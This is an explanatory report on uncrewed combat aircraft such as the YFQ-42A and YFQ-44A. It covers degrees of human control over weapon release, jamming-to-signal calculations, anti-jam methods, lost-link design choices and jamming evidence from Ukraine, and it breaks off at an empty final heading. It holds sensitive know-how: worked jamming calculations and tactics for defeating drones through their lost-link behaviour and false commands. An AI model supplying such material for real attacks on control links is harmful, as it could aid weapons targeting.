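# Autonomous Combat Aircraft: Human Control Under Jamming and the Risk of Escalation

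## Uncrewed fighters, the radio link and the degrees of human control

An uncrewed combat aircraft is a jet built to fight with no pilot aboard, flown by software, a remote operator or both. The United States has begun to buy such aircraft under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which pairs uncrewed jets with crewed fighters. The first models are General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury. Both have fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert in California, the Fury in July 2026 and the Vengeance in November, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). The target was digital each time, so neither test shows whether the missile would have hit a real aircraft. Turkey and Australia have carried out similar firings with their own jets, according to Rogoway's *YFQ-42A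 Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026).

The person who controls an uncrewed fighter sits somewhere else. In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot for the first time took control of an uncrewed Fury in flight (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The pilot's control depends on a data link, the radio connection that carries commands to the aircraft and sensor data back. An enemy can jam the link by transmitting radio energy that prevents the receiver from picking out the signal. Designers therefore have to decide before take-off what the aircraft may do when nobody can reach it, and above all whether it may attack.

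### Why air forces want them

The first reason for building uncrewed fighters is cost. The US Air Force has shrunk since the 1990s, partly because combat aircraft cost so much to develop, buy and operate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), Air Force officials estimate that a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) might cost about a third as much as a crewed fighter. They also expect operators to train largely in simulation, which would save flying hours and maintenance. These forecasts come from the service that wants the aircraft, and full production has barely started. FlightGlobal (2026) adds that industry cannot build traditional fighters in the numbers that Western air forces want, a limit that money alone does not remove.

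When the U.S. Air Force awarded production contracts in June 2026, it said it planned to have more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in the long run (*Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*). Rogoway gives an intermediate goal of at least 500 by 2032. The Air Force hopes that such a fleet could overwhelm air defences like China's, operate from many small bases, and carry sensors and missiles further forward than a commander would want to send a pilot, since no crew would die if an aircraft were shot down.

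Remote control alone would keep the pilot out of danger, but it would do much less to increase the number of aircraft a force can fly. In 2023 an Air Force official described a notional plan to pair two CCAs with each of about 500 crewed fighters. A fighter pilot cannot hand-fly two more jets from the cockpit, so software has to do most of the flying.

### Flying alone and choosing a target

The word "drone" covers machines that differ in which tasks a person does and which are automated. A person steers a remotely piloted aircraft over the data link, usually with a good deal of automatic help. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Future Force* points out that existing aircraft, some of them crewed, already use automatic take-off and landing, navigation between set points, ground-collision avoidance and a programmed return when the link fails.

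In an aircraft that flies itself, software works the controls and a person assigns tasks. The CCA prototypes work this way. According to FlightGlobal, they carry two separate kinds of software. One keeps the jet in the air and on course, and the other, which the Air Force calls mission autonomy, takes tasks from human pilots, sends back sensor data and handles the use of air-to-air weapons.

Whether a weapon selects its own target has little to do with how well it flies. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radar transmitters and destroys them, dates from the early 1990s, decades before the first CCA flew. No person chooses the individual radar, so Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* counts the Harpy as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. A CCA could fly a whole sortie without anyone touching the controls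 and still wait for a person to choose the target.

### One engagement, from detection to impact

Suppose a pilot in a crewed fighter has sent one CCA ahead, and an unknown aircraft approaches.

The first step is detection, in which the CCA's radar picks up an unidentified aircraft or another aircraft passes on its position, and the data link puts the contact on the pilot's display. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft detected Iraqi ones at an average distance of 77 kilometres, according to Scientific American's *Future “Top Guns” Will Be Battle Managers Flying Bigger, Slower Aircraft*. A person can direct the search, but electronics detect the aircraft, as they do on crewed fighters.

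Identification is harder. Combat aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which answers a coded radar signal with a coded reply. The right reply marks a friend. *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (Stillion, 2015) explains that an aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, or a friend with a broken transponder or the wrong code. Over North Vietnam, a few enemy MiGs might be flying among hundreds of American aircraft. If, for illustration, there were 200 American aircraft and four MiGs, and one American transponder in twenty failed, ten of the fourteen silent aircraft would be friendly. American crews did face this problem, and they mostly closed in until they could see their targets, which gave up the advantage of their long-range missiles.

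Better equipment has made aircraft easier to identify. By 1971 some American F-4 fighters could detect replies from MiGs' transponders up to 110 kilometres away, and the later F-15 compared details of a radar echo, such as those produced by engine blades, with stored data on known aircraft types. On an uncrewed fighter, software can make the identification, and a person can check it if the radio link carries enough data.

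A person then judges that the contact is hostile, that the rules in force allow an attack and that the moment is right, and sends approval over the data link. The CCA moves into a good firing position and launches.

After launch the person can usually do very little, so the last dependable chance to prevent the attack is just before release. Many modern missiles are "fire and forget", meaning they steer themselves to a target that a human has already identified.

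Two minutes of jamming could be enough to cut off the human operator from first detection to missile impact. In 1991, coalition aircraft fired their missiles at an average of just over 17.5 kilometres from the target. If first detection comes at 77 kilometres and two jets fly head-on at 300 metres a second each, they take about 100 seconds to close to 17.5 kilometres. A missile that averages a kilometre a second covers the remaining distance in under 20 seconds.

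### In, on and out of the loop

Specialists classify weapons by a person's role in approving an attack. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. The CCA in the example finds the unidentified aircraft, follows it and waits for approval. If the link fails before approval arrives, the CCA does not shoot.

With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless a supervisor stops it. The pilot might see the intended target on a display and have ten seconds to refuse. If the link fails in that time, the refusal cannot get through, and the attack goes ahead unless the designers have programmed the weapon to cancel it when the link is lost.

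With a human out of the loop, no one can approve or stop an attack once the weapon is switched on. People still decide beforehand when to switch it on, where to send it and what kinds of target it may strike.

An aircraft with a human in the loop therefore cannot attack while it is jammed. One with a human on the loop can still attack, but its supervisor can no longer stop it, so by choosing when to jam, the enemy also chooses when the aircraft becomes, in practice, a weapon with a human out of the loop.

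The labels depend on who chooses the target, not on whether anyone can call the weapon back. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), which uses the same three terms, puts fire-and-forget missiles in the human-in-the-loop category because a person picks the target before launch.

### One aircraft, several designs

A label for the degree of human control also fits a single function better than a whole aircraft. Software can steer a jet clear of the ground without human approval. When a missile is seconds away, designers may well let the aircraft turn hard and release decoys by itself, since waiting for approval would mean losing it and the manoeuvre threatens nobody. Firing back at whoever launched the missile is an attack on people, even if the software classifies it as self-defence, and designers can require approval for it on an aircraft that evades missiles automatically.

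The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, made this kind of division between human and software in its Air Combat Evolution programme. According to DARPA's *ACE*, a person may set the overall strategy, choose and rank the targets and pick the weapon, while software handles the details of manoeuvre and tactics.

The degree of human control can also change without any change to the machine. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. Just Security cites this as an example of a weapon that could run autonomously but that its users restrict by procedure. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes the scholar Brian Cox, who similarly describes a single system that can work with a human in, on or out of the loop, as the operator prefers.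 An outside observer who photographs the aircraft, or even examines a wreck, may not be able to tell which setting was in use.

Official statements also leave the degree of human control partly unclear. The U.S. Air Force promises in its release on the Fury's test shot, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". General Dale White, a senior acquisition officer, says in the same release that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The release does not define those parameters. The two statements are consistent if the pilot approves a particular target and software then aims and launches the weapon. They are much harder to reconcile if the pilot specifies only an area of sky and a type of aircraft, because the software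 would then pick the target.

### Visual range and the dogfight

Air combat within visual range is close manoeuvring combat, or dogfighting. Beyond visual range, crews fire missiles at targets they see only through sensors. Visual range is short. Stillion writes that a pilot who searches the sky without a cue about where to look is unlikely to notice another aircraft until it is about two nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) away, because sharp central vision covers a cone only about two degrees wide.

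Stillion, a former Air Force navigator, compiled records of more than 1,450 claimed air-to-air victories from 1965 onwards and sorted them by weapon. Guns accounted for over 200 in the 1970s and 26 in the 1980s. Missiles fired from beyond visual range later accounted for the largest share. In the Gulf War, coalition pilots scored 33 victories and had to manoeuvre hard for only four of them, according to Scientific American.

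The trend is clear, though there is less evidence for its later years. Pilots' claims far exceed real losses (Stillion estimates that the true total is less than half the number claimed), but this matters little for the mix of weapons. More seriously, the database holds just 59 claims for its last 23 years, it stops before the wars of the past decade, and the United States has not fought an air force of comparable strength since 1945. Close combat could also return if crews cannot identify targets from a distance, which is why it persisted over Vietnam.

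Dogfighting "should be rare in the future", DARPA wrote in *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), and the agency was automating it mainly to give pilots confidence that software can handle a hard fight. New fighter pilots learn dogfighting for much the same reason. A dogfight has a clear goal, a measurable result and known physical limits, so instructors can judge the software as they would a student. DARPA wanted pilots to trust the software at close range before it moved on to fights beyond visual range. By 2023, such software was flying a modified F-16 in real dogfighting exercises.

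A dogfight exercise leaves out most of the engagement described above. Both sides know from the start who the opponent is, and nobody has to decide whether to attack. A program that wins every bout may still be no better at telling an enemy from a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed.

### When the link fails

To keep a human in the loop for every attack while software does the flying, an air force needs a data link that always works, and recent wars give little reason to count on one. In Ukraine, Russian jammers have repeatedly disrupted tactical data links, satellite navigation and drone operations, and units fell back on voice and couriers at critical moments, according to the Mitchell Institute's *Tactical C2 Imperative* (2026).

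An aircraft's lost-link behaviour is what it does when its radio link fails. Frank Kendall, then US Air Force secretary, described a cautious version to Breaking Defense (2024) in September 2024. Armed CCAs would need a direct, line-of-sight link to their controller, and any that lost communications would return home by default, "which takes them out of the fight". This rule keeps the decision to attack with a person, but it also lets an enemy defeat the aircraft by jamming its link instead of shooting at it. Jamming becomes more useful to the enemy as an air force relies more on CCAs to make up its numbers.

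Less cautious settings would let the aircraft stay on station and only watch, defend itself, finish an attack that a person approved before the link went down, or look for new targets inside an area marked out in advance. Even finishing an approved attack is risky, because the situation may have changed since the approval. A target flying at 300 metres a second moves 90 kilometres in five minutes, and if the aircraft has lost track of it, its software must determine whether the next contact is the same one. Just Security describes an equivalent problem on land, in which a commander approves a strike on a formation of tanks, which scatters within twenty minutes. The Pentagon's definitions do not settle whether the approval still covers a lone tank nearby.

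### Two kinds of stability

These settings matter to more people than the pilots involved, because air forces also fly near one another in peacetime and in crises. Crisis stability means that neither side in a confrontation gains by striking first. If two rivals keep their fighters on a few exposed airfields, whoever bombs first wins the air war. Each then has a reason to strike early even if both would prefer peace, so crisis stability is low. Stability is higher if the fighters would survive a first strike and could hit back, because each side then risks little by waiting.

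Strategic stability is broader than crisis stability because it also requires weak incentives to race for new weapons. Two countries may have no reason to strike first this year but still be spending heavily to avoid falling behind over the next ten years.

A war can also spread through inadvertent escalation, in which actions widen the conflict without being meant to. For example, a country that jams a rival's uncrewed jets near its coast may only mean to keep them away. But the jets' lost-link behaviour, which the rival set beforehand and the jamming country probably cannot see, determines whether they turn for home or carry on with an attack.

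## What jamming does to each form of control

The receiver on a jammed data link gets both the controller's signal and the jammer's. The jamming-to-signal ratio is the jammer's received power divided by the controller's. If the ratio is high enough, the receiver cannot pick out the controller's message. Engineers can therefore estimate with a short calculation when a person can still reach an uncrewed fighter and when its programmed lost-link behaviour takes over.

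### Power and distance

Radio energy spreads out as it travels, so doubling the distance from a transmitter cuts the power that reaches a receiver to a quarter. In free space, with nothing to block or reflect the signals, the ratio for a one-way link is:

J/S = (jammer power ÷ transmitter power) × (link distance ÷ jammer distance)² × (receiver antenna gain towards jammer ÷ receiver antenna gain towards transmitter)

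Both powers are effective radiated powers, which combine a transmitter's output with how tightly its antenna concentrates that output towards the receiver. Link distance is measured from the transmitter to the receiver, and jammer distance from the jammer to the same receiver. Antenna gain measures how well the receiver's antenna picks up signals from a given direction. RF Essentials' *How do I calculate the effective radiated power* gives the formula with these antenna terms. *Objective 3.10*, a US Air Force Academy lesson, derives a simpler version for an antenna that receives equally well from the directions of the transmitter and the jammer.

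Suppose a controller sends commands to an uncrewed fighter at 50 watts, and an enemy 100 kilometres from the aircraft jams its receiver at 10 kilowatts. The antenna gains are equal, so the last term is one, and the jammer has 200 times the controller's power. If the controller is 20 kilometres from the aircraft, the distance term is (20 ÷ 100)², or 0.04, and the ratio is 8. If the controller is 200 kilometres away and the jammer is unchanged, the distance term is 4 and the ratio is 800.

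Engineers usually give these ratios in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which each extra 10 dB multiplies the ratio by ten. A ratio of 1 (equal signals) is 0 dB, a ratio of 8 is 9 dB, and a ratio of 800 is 29 dB.

A radio can work through jamming stronger than its own signal by spreading each message over a much wider band of frequencies than the message needs. The receiver uses a shared code to reassemble the message, and the same step spreads out the jammer's energy. The resulting improvement in the ratio of jamming to signal is called processing gain. A gain of 20 dB divides the ratio by 100, which cuts it from 8 to 0.08 at 20 kilometres, where the link keeps working, but only from 800 to 8 at 200 kilometres, where the link fails.

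With that gain, the controller's signal matches the jammer's at about 71 kilometres. Without it, the limit is about 7 kilometres. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (Warrington, 2022) calls this limit the parity distance and argues that jamming planners focus too much on the jammer's strength and too little on the length of the link. They may report a link as broken even though the two radios have moved close enough together to overpower the jamming. In free space, the parity distance is proportional to the jammer's distance, so a jammer that closes from 100 kilometres to 50 halves the controller's reach.

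Parity between signal and jamming is only a rough dividing line, because receivers differ in how much interference they tolerate. *Objective 3.10* works through a case in which an aircraft jams the radio of a missile site that can still read a signal about 17 times weaker than the jamming. At 75 kilometres, the jamming is just too weak to break the link. At 50 kilometres, it is more than twice as strong as at 75, and the link fails. Real links also depart from the formula's assumptions. Near the ground, reflections make signals fade much faster with distance, and when a jet turns, its wing can block the signal between its antenna and the controller.

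### Losing one direction

A jammer can attack only a receiver, as GlobalSpec's *EW 102* explains. Its energy must reach the uncrewed aircraft to block commands, but blocking the sensor data coming back means reaching the controller, who may be much further from the jammer. One direction of the link can therefore fail while the other still works.

When jamming blocks only the commands, the pilot can watch the aircraft approach a target but cannot approve or stop the attack. When it blocks only the sensor data, the pilot can still send orders but has to rely on an old picture, and may approve an attack on an aircraft that has since turned away. A general order to hold fire would still be useful, because it doesn't require a current picture.

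The pilot may also be unsure whether an order arrived. If the CCA receives an approval but jamming blocks its acknowledgement, the pilot might fire a second missile at the same target or assume that the CCA is not about to fire.

### Anti-jam methods and their costs

In frequency hopping, the transmitter and receiver switch frequencies together in an order that looks random to anyone without the code. To follow them, a jammer has to detect each new frequency, retune and get its own signal to the receiver before the next hop. Argos Press' *Communications Electronic Protection* calculates how far away such a jammer could be and still keep up if its electronics worked instantly. The limit is about 1,000 kilometres at 100 hops a second and about 10 kilometres at 10,000 hops a second.

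Link 16, a data link that many Western aircraft use, hops tens of thousands of times a second over 51 frequencies. Each pulse lasts only 6.4 millionths of a second, so a jammer that tries to follow the hops will be too late if the path through it is two kilometres longer than the direct path. An enemy can instead jam all 51 frequencies at once, but that divides the jammer's power among them. Link 16 also spreads each pulse by a factor of 6.4. Together, hopping and spreading could multiply the power a jammer needs by up to about 330, or 25 dB, so the 20 dB in the worked example is realistic.

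Protection against jamming reduces a link's capacity and makes it more complex. According to Argos Press, Link 16 carries between 30,000 and 119,000 bits a second after error correction, and the fastest setting cuts its maximum range from 700 nautical miles to 300. Both radios must also stay precisely synchronised. Some systems do this by sending a short signal before each message, and a jammer that blocks this signal blocks the whole message. An accurate shared clock avoids this weakness.

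A directional antenna changes the last term of the formula. If the aircraft's antenna is ten times more sensitive towards the controller than towards the jammer, the ratio falls by a factor of ten. In the 200-kilometre case, it falls from 8 to 0.8, just enough to restore the link. The antenna has to stay pointed at the controller while the jet turns and rolls, and it doesn't help if the jammer lies in the same direction. Some antennas instead create a blind spot, or null, towards the jammer. Argos Press notes that this is hard to do in networks whose members move quickly.

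Directional antennas are more useful for commands than for sensor data. A CCA flying ahead of its controller can receive commands with its antenna pointed backwards, away from an enemy in front. To receive sensor data, the crewed fighter has to point its antenna forwards at the CCA, and the enemy jammer may be directly beyond it.

Relays break a long link into shorter ones. Suppose the controller is 200 kilometres behind the aircraft and the jammer is 100 kilometres in front, with the same powers and 20 dB of processing gain. Two well-placed relays are enough to maintain the link, but a single relay on the line between controller and aircraft is not quite enough wherever it flies, because either the relay or the aircraft loses its incoming signal.

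Each relay is another aircraft to buy, protect and keep in position. Argos Press warns that an automatic relay can pass on the jamming along with the message. A further difficulty is that the American F-22 and F-35 use incompatible data links, according to the U.S. Air Force's *gatewayONE and attritableONE test moves joint force one step closer*. In one trial, a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft carried equipment that connected an F-22 to five F-35s, Janes reported. In another, an XQ-58A Valkyrie drone carried equipment to translate between the two links, but Shephard Media's *USAF makes strides in stealthy connectivity, hypersonics and use of AI* says that connectivity failed after take-off. The drone kept flying semi-autonomously with the fighters despite the failure.

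The simplest remedy is to put the controller nearby. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control an MQ-20, a jet drone standing in for a CCA, over a tactical data link, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit*. Nearby control is the 20-kilometre case in the worked example, where the link survives jamming that would cut off a controller 200 kilometres away. But it brings a pilot closer to the enemy, which defeats part of the purpose of sending an uncrewed jet. The pilot also has to supervise the drone while flying a fighter, and every transmission may help the enemy find that fighter.

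Control can pass from one aircraft to another. In the U.S. Air Force's *Senior Leaders hold Background Briefing on Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2022), Major General Scott Jobe described a pilot taking "custody" of a collaborative combat aircraft after take-off. In principle, a closer fighter could take over when the first controller's link weakens. Both controllers would need compatible radios and message formats, and the handover would have to happen before the first link became too weak to complete it.

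### Video and short messages

A link also resists jamming better when the person using it needs less data. Argos Press defines spreading gain as the width of the transmitted band divided by the width the original signal needs. A radio that keeps the same band but sends data ten times more slowly gains roughly another 10 dB.

Live video is hard to send under jamming because it needs a high data rate. A compressed stream might need three million bits a second, 100 times what Link 16 carries in its standard mode. An approval could fit into 300 bits, which the same link could transmit in a hundredth of a second. The radio could repeat the approval several times, or send it in a burst too short for some jammers to detect and respond to.

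Short messages are enough to control CCAs because their pilots do not steer them by video. Jobe expected pilots to issue "behavioral commands", such as an order to fly in formation. The Fury's test shot in July 2026 needed little more than such a command. *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) gives Anduril's account of the shot, in which the aircraft's software received a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage, and it fired.

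For a person to approve an attack, the link must carry the evidence for the decision as well as the short approval message. In combat beyond visual range, the target's position, speed and identification data may be enough, and they take up little capacity. A person judging whether a vehicle on the ground is military may want to see an image of it, which takes up much more. The same jammed link could therefore carry enough information for a person to approve an air-to-air shot but too little for a ground attack.

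Approval messages also need protection from forgery. Argos Press notes that some encrypted radios are vulnerable to delayed replay, in which an enemy records a genuine transmission and sends it again later. An approval that names one target and expires after a few seconds would be much less useful to replay than a general permission to fire.

### Losing satellite navigation

Jamming satellite navigation stops the aircraft from receiving the signals it uses to work out its position, but the pilot's commands may still reach it.

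Navigation signals are easy to overpower because they come from satellites about 20,000 kilometres up. If a satellite's effective power is 500 watts, the same 10-kilowatt jammer at 100 kilometres produces a jamming-to-signal ratio of 800,000, or 59 dB. That is 1,000 times the ratio on the 200-kilometre command link, so navigation receivers depend even more on processing gain and on antennas that reject signals from the jammer's direction.

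An aircraft without satellite navigation can estimate its position from its own measured movements, but the error grows with time. This affects human control most when the aircraft has orders to stay inside an area, because it may cross the boundary without detecting that it has. If the data link still works, a controller might notice the drift and correct it. If jamming blocks both satellite navigation and the data link, as it has at times in Ukraine, an aircraft with permission to attack only inside the area could attack targets outside it.

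Jamming satellite navigation can also break the data link. If the radios take their shared time from navigation satellites, losing those signals for long enough could put the radios out of sync.

### How much time a person has

Close combat leaves very little time for remote control. *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (Moscioni, 2025) reports that an AI-flown F-16 entered practice dogfights at more than 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed, 2,000 feet pass in 1.1 seconds.

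A satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a radio signal takes about 0.24 seconds to travel up to it and down again. A remote pilot would see each event that much later, and the pilot's command would take another 0.24 seconds to reach the aircraft. A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when an expected light comes on, and longer to recognise a situation and choose what to do. Even the simplest response would use up about 0.73 seconds of the 1.1, during which the aircraft would travel 390 metres. A satellite in low orbit could cut the signal's travel time to a few thousandths of a second, but it would not shorten the pilot's reaction time.

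Approving a long-range shot is easier than flying the jet by hand over a satellite link, because half a second of delay hardly matters. Two jets closing at 600 metres a second from 60 kilometres apart have 100 seconds before they meet. If the uncrewed jet is to fire at 20 kilometres, the person has about 67 seconds to approve the shot. In May 2026 a pilot in an F-35 on the ground sent manoeuvre commands and new coordinates to an airborne MQ-20 over a beyond-line-of-sight connection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*. Such commands tolerate a short delay far better than hand-flying does.

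Other delays can be longer than the signal's travel time. Link 16 users take turns transmitting within a 12-second cycle, so a radio with only one turn per cycle could wait almost 12 seconds to send an approval.

The pilot's attention may be the tightest limit. Major Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, writes in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026) that a fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy might be able to give an uncrewed aircraft only one command every five minutes. That is three times as long as the 100-second approach, so approval could come too late even if the link worked perfectly. Search therefore wants manuals to treat the operator's availability as part of a task's difficulty, alongside signal delay and dropouts.

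### What the aircraft does alone

Designers have several choices of lost-link behaviour, and they can combine them.

| Lost-link behaviour | Who chooses the target | What jamming achieves | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | No one, since the aircraft does not attack | Takes the aircraft out of the fight | The enemy may predict the route home |
| Loiter | No one, unless the link comes back | Delays the attack | The aircraft burns fuel and becomes an easier target |
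| Attack only pre-approved targets | A person, before the link failed | Blocks new targets and late cancellations | The approval may be out of date |
| Defend itself | Software, if the setting allows it to fire back | Blocks other attacks | The software may misread a manoeuvre as an attack |
| Attack freely within an area | Software, within limits a person has set | Removes supervision while attacks continue | The aircraft may misidentify a target or misjudge its own position |

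Returning is the easiest behaviour to predict and test. It also gives an enemy a reason to attack links early in a crisis.

A jammed aircraft can regain contact without flying all the way home. In the worked example, the aircraft was 200 kilometres from its controller and 100 from the jammer. Flying 76 kilometres straight back towards the controller, which takes just over four minutes at 300 metres a second, brings it close enough to the controller and far enough from the jammer to restore the link. The aircraft misses the engagement but can take new orders afterwards. Loitering in place works only if the jammer moves, stops transmitting or loses its line of sight.

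When an aircraft attacks only pre-approved targets, each shot still follows from a human choice. Pentagon policy makes a similar distinction for weapons that need a person to select the target. The approval needs limits, though. Designers could make it expire after 20 seconds, or as soon as the aircraft loses track of the target. Pre-approval is much easier for a fixed radar site than for a moving jet, because the site will probably be in the same place when the aircraft arrives.

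The software must do much more when an aircraft is given an area to defend. In December 2025 the US Navy flew two BQM-177A target jets under the control of autonomy software, according to NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft*. A virtual F/A-18 directed them to defend patrol locations, and when two simulated enemy aircraft approached, the jets responded as tasked. The Navy's account does not mention jamming or a live attack. The demonstration shows that an aircraft can act on a task defined by place, but not how well the software would identify real aircraft there without a person checking.

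An autonomous aircraft can make mistakes even when told to stay inside an area. On the first live flight of the autonomy software in one of the CCAs, the task was to hold a height and speed within a defined part of the map. Search writes that the aircraft made an inappropriate turn, and Search intervened by commanding a pre-planned heading. That command would not have reached the aircraft if the link had been jammed.

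Search contrasts traditional aircraft with AI agents. When a traditional aircraft loses contact, it follows a fixed set of approved actions, so its operators know in advance what it will do. An AI agent may find a solution its operator did not expect, and Search argues that operators should judge such surprises on their merits instead of treating each one as a fault. This makes sense while someone can watch and intervene. Nobody can during jamming, which is a strong argument for fixed rules on weapons even if an agent does the flying. However, an enemy who has seen the aircraft respond to jamming several times can plan around fixed rules.

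Designers must also choose how long the aircraft waits before it treats the link as lost. If it waits one second, an ordinary turn that blocks the antenna could send it home. If it waits 30 seconds, an aircraft closing on its opponent at 600 metres a second will be 18 kilometres nearer before any lost-link rule takes effect.

### How each form of control fails

With a human in the loop, a weapon holds fire when jamming cuts its link to the pilot. This protects people the software might have misidentified, but it can be dangerous for crewed fighters that were counting on the CCA's missiles. If jamming starts after the pilot approves a shot but before the aircraft fires, the pilot can no longer withdraw the approval, and the aircraft can still fire unless the approval expires or the aircraft cancels it when contact fails.

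With a human on the loop, the aircraft acts unless its supervisor objects. Jamming removes this veto because the aircraft receives no signal whether the supervisor has no objection or has sent one that was blocked.

Designers can build the aircraft to cancel the attack when the link fails, but a general lost-link timer may not be enough. If the supervisor has 10 seconds to refuse and the timer takes 15 seconds to run out, the weapon fires before the aircraft registers the loss. The aircraft needs to confirm contact with the supervisor just before it fires.

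The aircraft also needs proof that contact works in both directions. A jammer might block the warning on its way to the supervisor while routine signals still reach the aircraft. The supervisor would see no target, send no veto and appear to consent. To prevent this, the aircraft could hold fire until the supervisor's equipment confirms that it has displayed that target. The supervisor might still miss the warning if they were looking elsewhere.

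With this safeguard, jamming stops an on-the-loop weapon from firing, just as it stops an in-the-loop one. Better radios can reduce how often jamming forces a choice between losing the ability to fire and losing the operator's ability to veto an attack. They cannot remove that choice, because a strong enough jammer at close enough range will eventually break the link.

When a human is out of the loop, jamming the data link does not affect whether the weapon attacks, because no human approves or can veto the attack.

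Air Force officials have sometimes grouped the first two designs together. Jobe said in 2022 that a human would be "in or on the loop" when a CCA engaged a target, which does not specify what the aircraft would do under jamming.

The U.S. Air Force's later promise to leave every weapon release to a person is firmer. It can keep that promise by programming the aircraft to hold fire without a valid approval. The Air Force also says the operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times", but the operator's ability to do so depends partly on enemy jamming.

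## What jamming has done to drones in war

Russia and Ukraine each build several million drones a year, and Reuters reported in November 2025 that jammers had become ubiquitous along the front. Their war offers more evidence than any other on what happens when a drone loses its link, though most of that evidence concerns small, cheap drones. The most common is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a quadcopter that an operator in video goggles flies into a target, often from as far as 10 kilometres away.

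### How many drones jamming brings down

The most detailed figures, in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025), come from a single Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas. The author, a former Slovak officer, served with the team for six months in 2024 and 2025. Russian jamming brought down the drone in 31% of the team's sorties. Ukrainian jammers that came on without warning caused about another 3% to fail, and interference from other drones at least 3% more. Only 43% of sorties hit the intended target with a working warhead, so the two sides' jamming caused about 60% of the failures.

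These figures may not hold for the rest of the front. Commanders sometimes ordered flights into areas where Russian jammers were almost certainly running, which raised losses. The success rate falls to between 20 and 30% if it counts as failures the missions the team turned down because of interference, bad weather or technical faults. Jajcay doesn't say how many sorties the team flew.

Evidence on Russia's long-range drones is more recent but less direct. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shahed-type drones, Iranian-designed propeller aircraft that fly hundreds of kilometres and explode on impact. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counts 54,538 launches in 2025, including decoys. About 3% hit something in January and February, and 17% in December. Anokhin attributes the rise partly to new 16-element antennas that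 resist Ukrainian jamming, but also to closer targets, onboard cameras that let operators steer, and the large number of drones launched. Anokhin counts every drone that did not hit as intercepted, so the data cannot separate jamming from gunfire. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, reports a 92% interception rate for May 2026, which has the same problem.

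Older estimates vary widely. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, put the share of Russian drones "lost" to electronic warfare (jamming, deception and related methods) at 45% over two months, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*. A Russian counter-drone unit claimed that 90% of Ukrainian FPVs near Bakhmut failed to reach their targets, according to The EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks*. The unit had an obvious interest in claiming a high number, and some of those drones lost their signal because of distance or terrain.

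More expensive weapons have also become less effective. Ukraine's armed forces told researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, that the hit rate of GMLRS satellite-guided rockets fell from nearly 70% in 2022 to about 30% in 2023 and 2024, and often to about 8% in 2025. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports these figures and notes that jamming matters against weapons that navigate by satellite. Russian air defences also got better at shooting the rockets down, so jamming explains only part of the fall.

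### How units exploit lost-link behaviour

Some jammed drones fly on, while others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian electronic warfare officer with the call sign "Secret" describes how to exploit drones that turn back. The unit jams the drone until it turns back, stops jamming so that it comes forward again, and repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel.

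A CCA that flew back towards its controller to restore its link would follow much the same rule. An enemy who recognised the pattern could keep the aircraft out of the fight by jamming only part of the time, which would also make the jammer harder to find.

Secret's unit also sent false commands. For a time it exploited an instruction that tells a drone to reconnect to its operator, which made the drone drop its real controller, fail to reconnect and fall to the ground. This tactic would be much harder to use against a military link that checks where each command came from. The officer also showed the reporters maps in which Russian drones began to detour around the unit's position after it set up its equipment. A detour uses fuel, so a jammer can shorten a drone's useful range even if it never brings one down.

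### Changing frequencies

The quickest response to jamming is to move to a frequency that the jammer doesn't cover. In 2023 FPV drones mostly used two bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. Molloy reports that by 2025 they were spread from roughly 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and that jamming units needed far more equipment to cover the whole range. Jamming coverage along the front still has gaps.

Operators have also replaced analogue video, which is vulnerable to jamming, with digital links that hop between frequencies. Anyone with a receiver on the right frequency could also watch the analogue picture and work out where the drone was heading. Jajcay's team still flew with unencrypted analogue radios, and a dozen teams might compete for a handful of frequencies. Some teams waited half an hour for a free frequency.

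Western manufacturers had to adapt as well. The American company Skydio told interviewers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that its older X2 drone used fixed frequencies, which suited Iraq and Afghanistan but left it very vulnerable to Russian jamming. Skydio's teams made more than 30 visits to Ukraine while developing a more resistant model.

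### Fibre-optic cable

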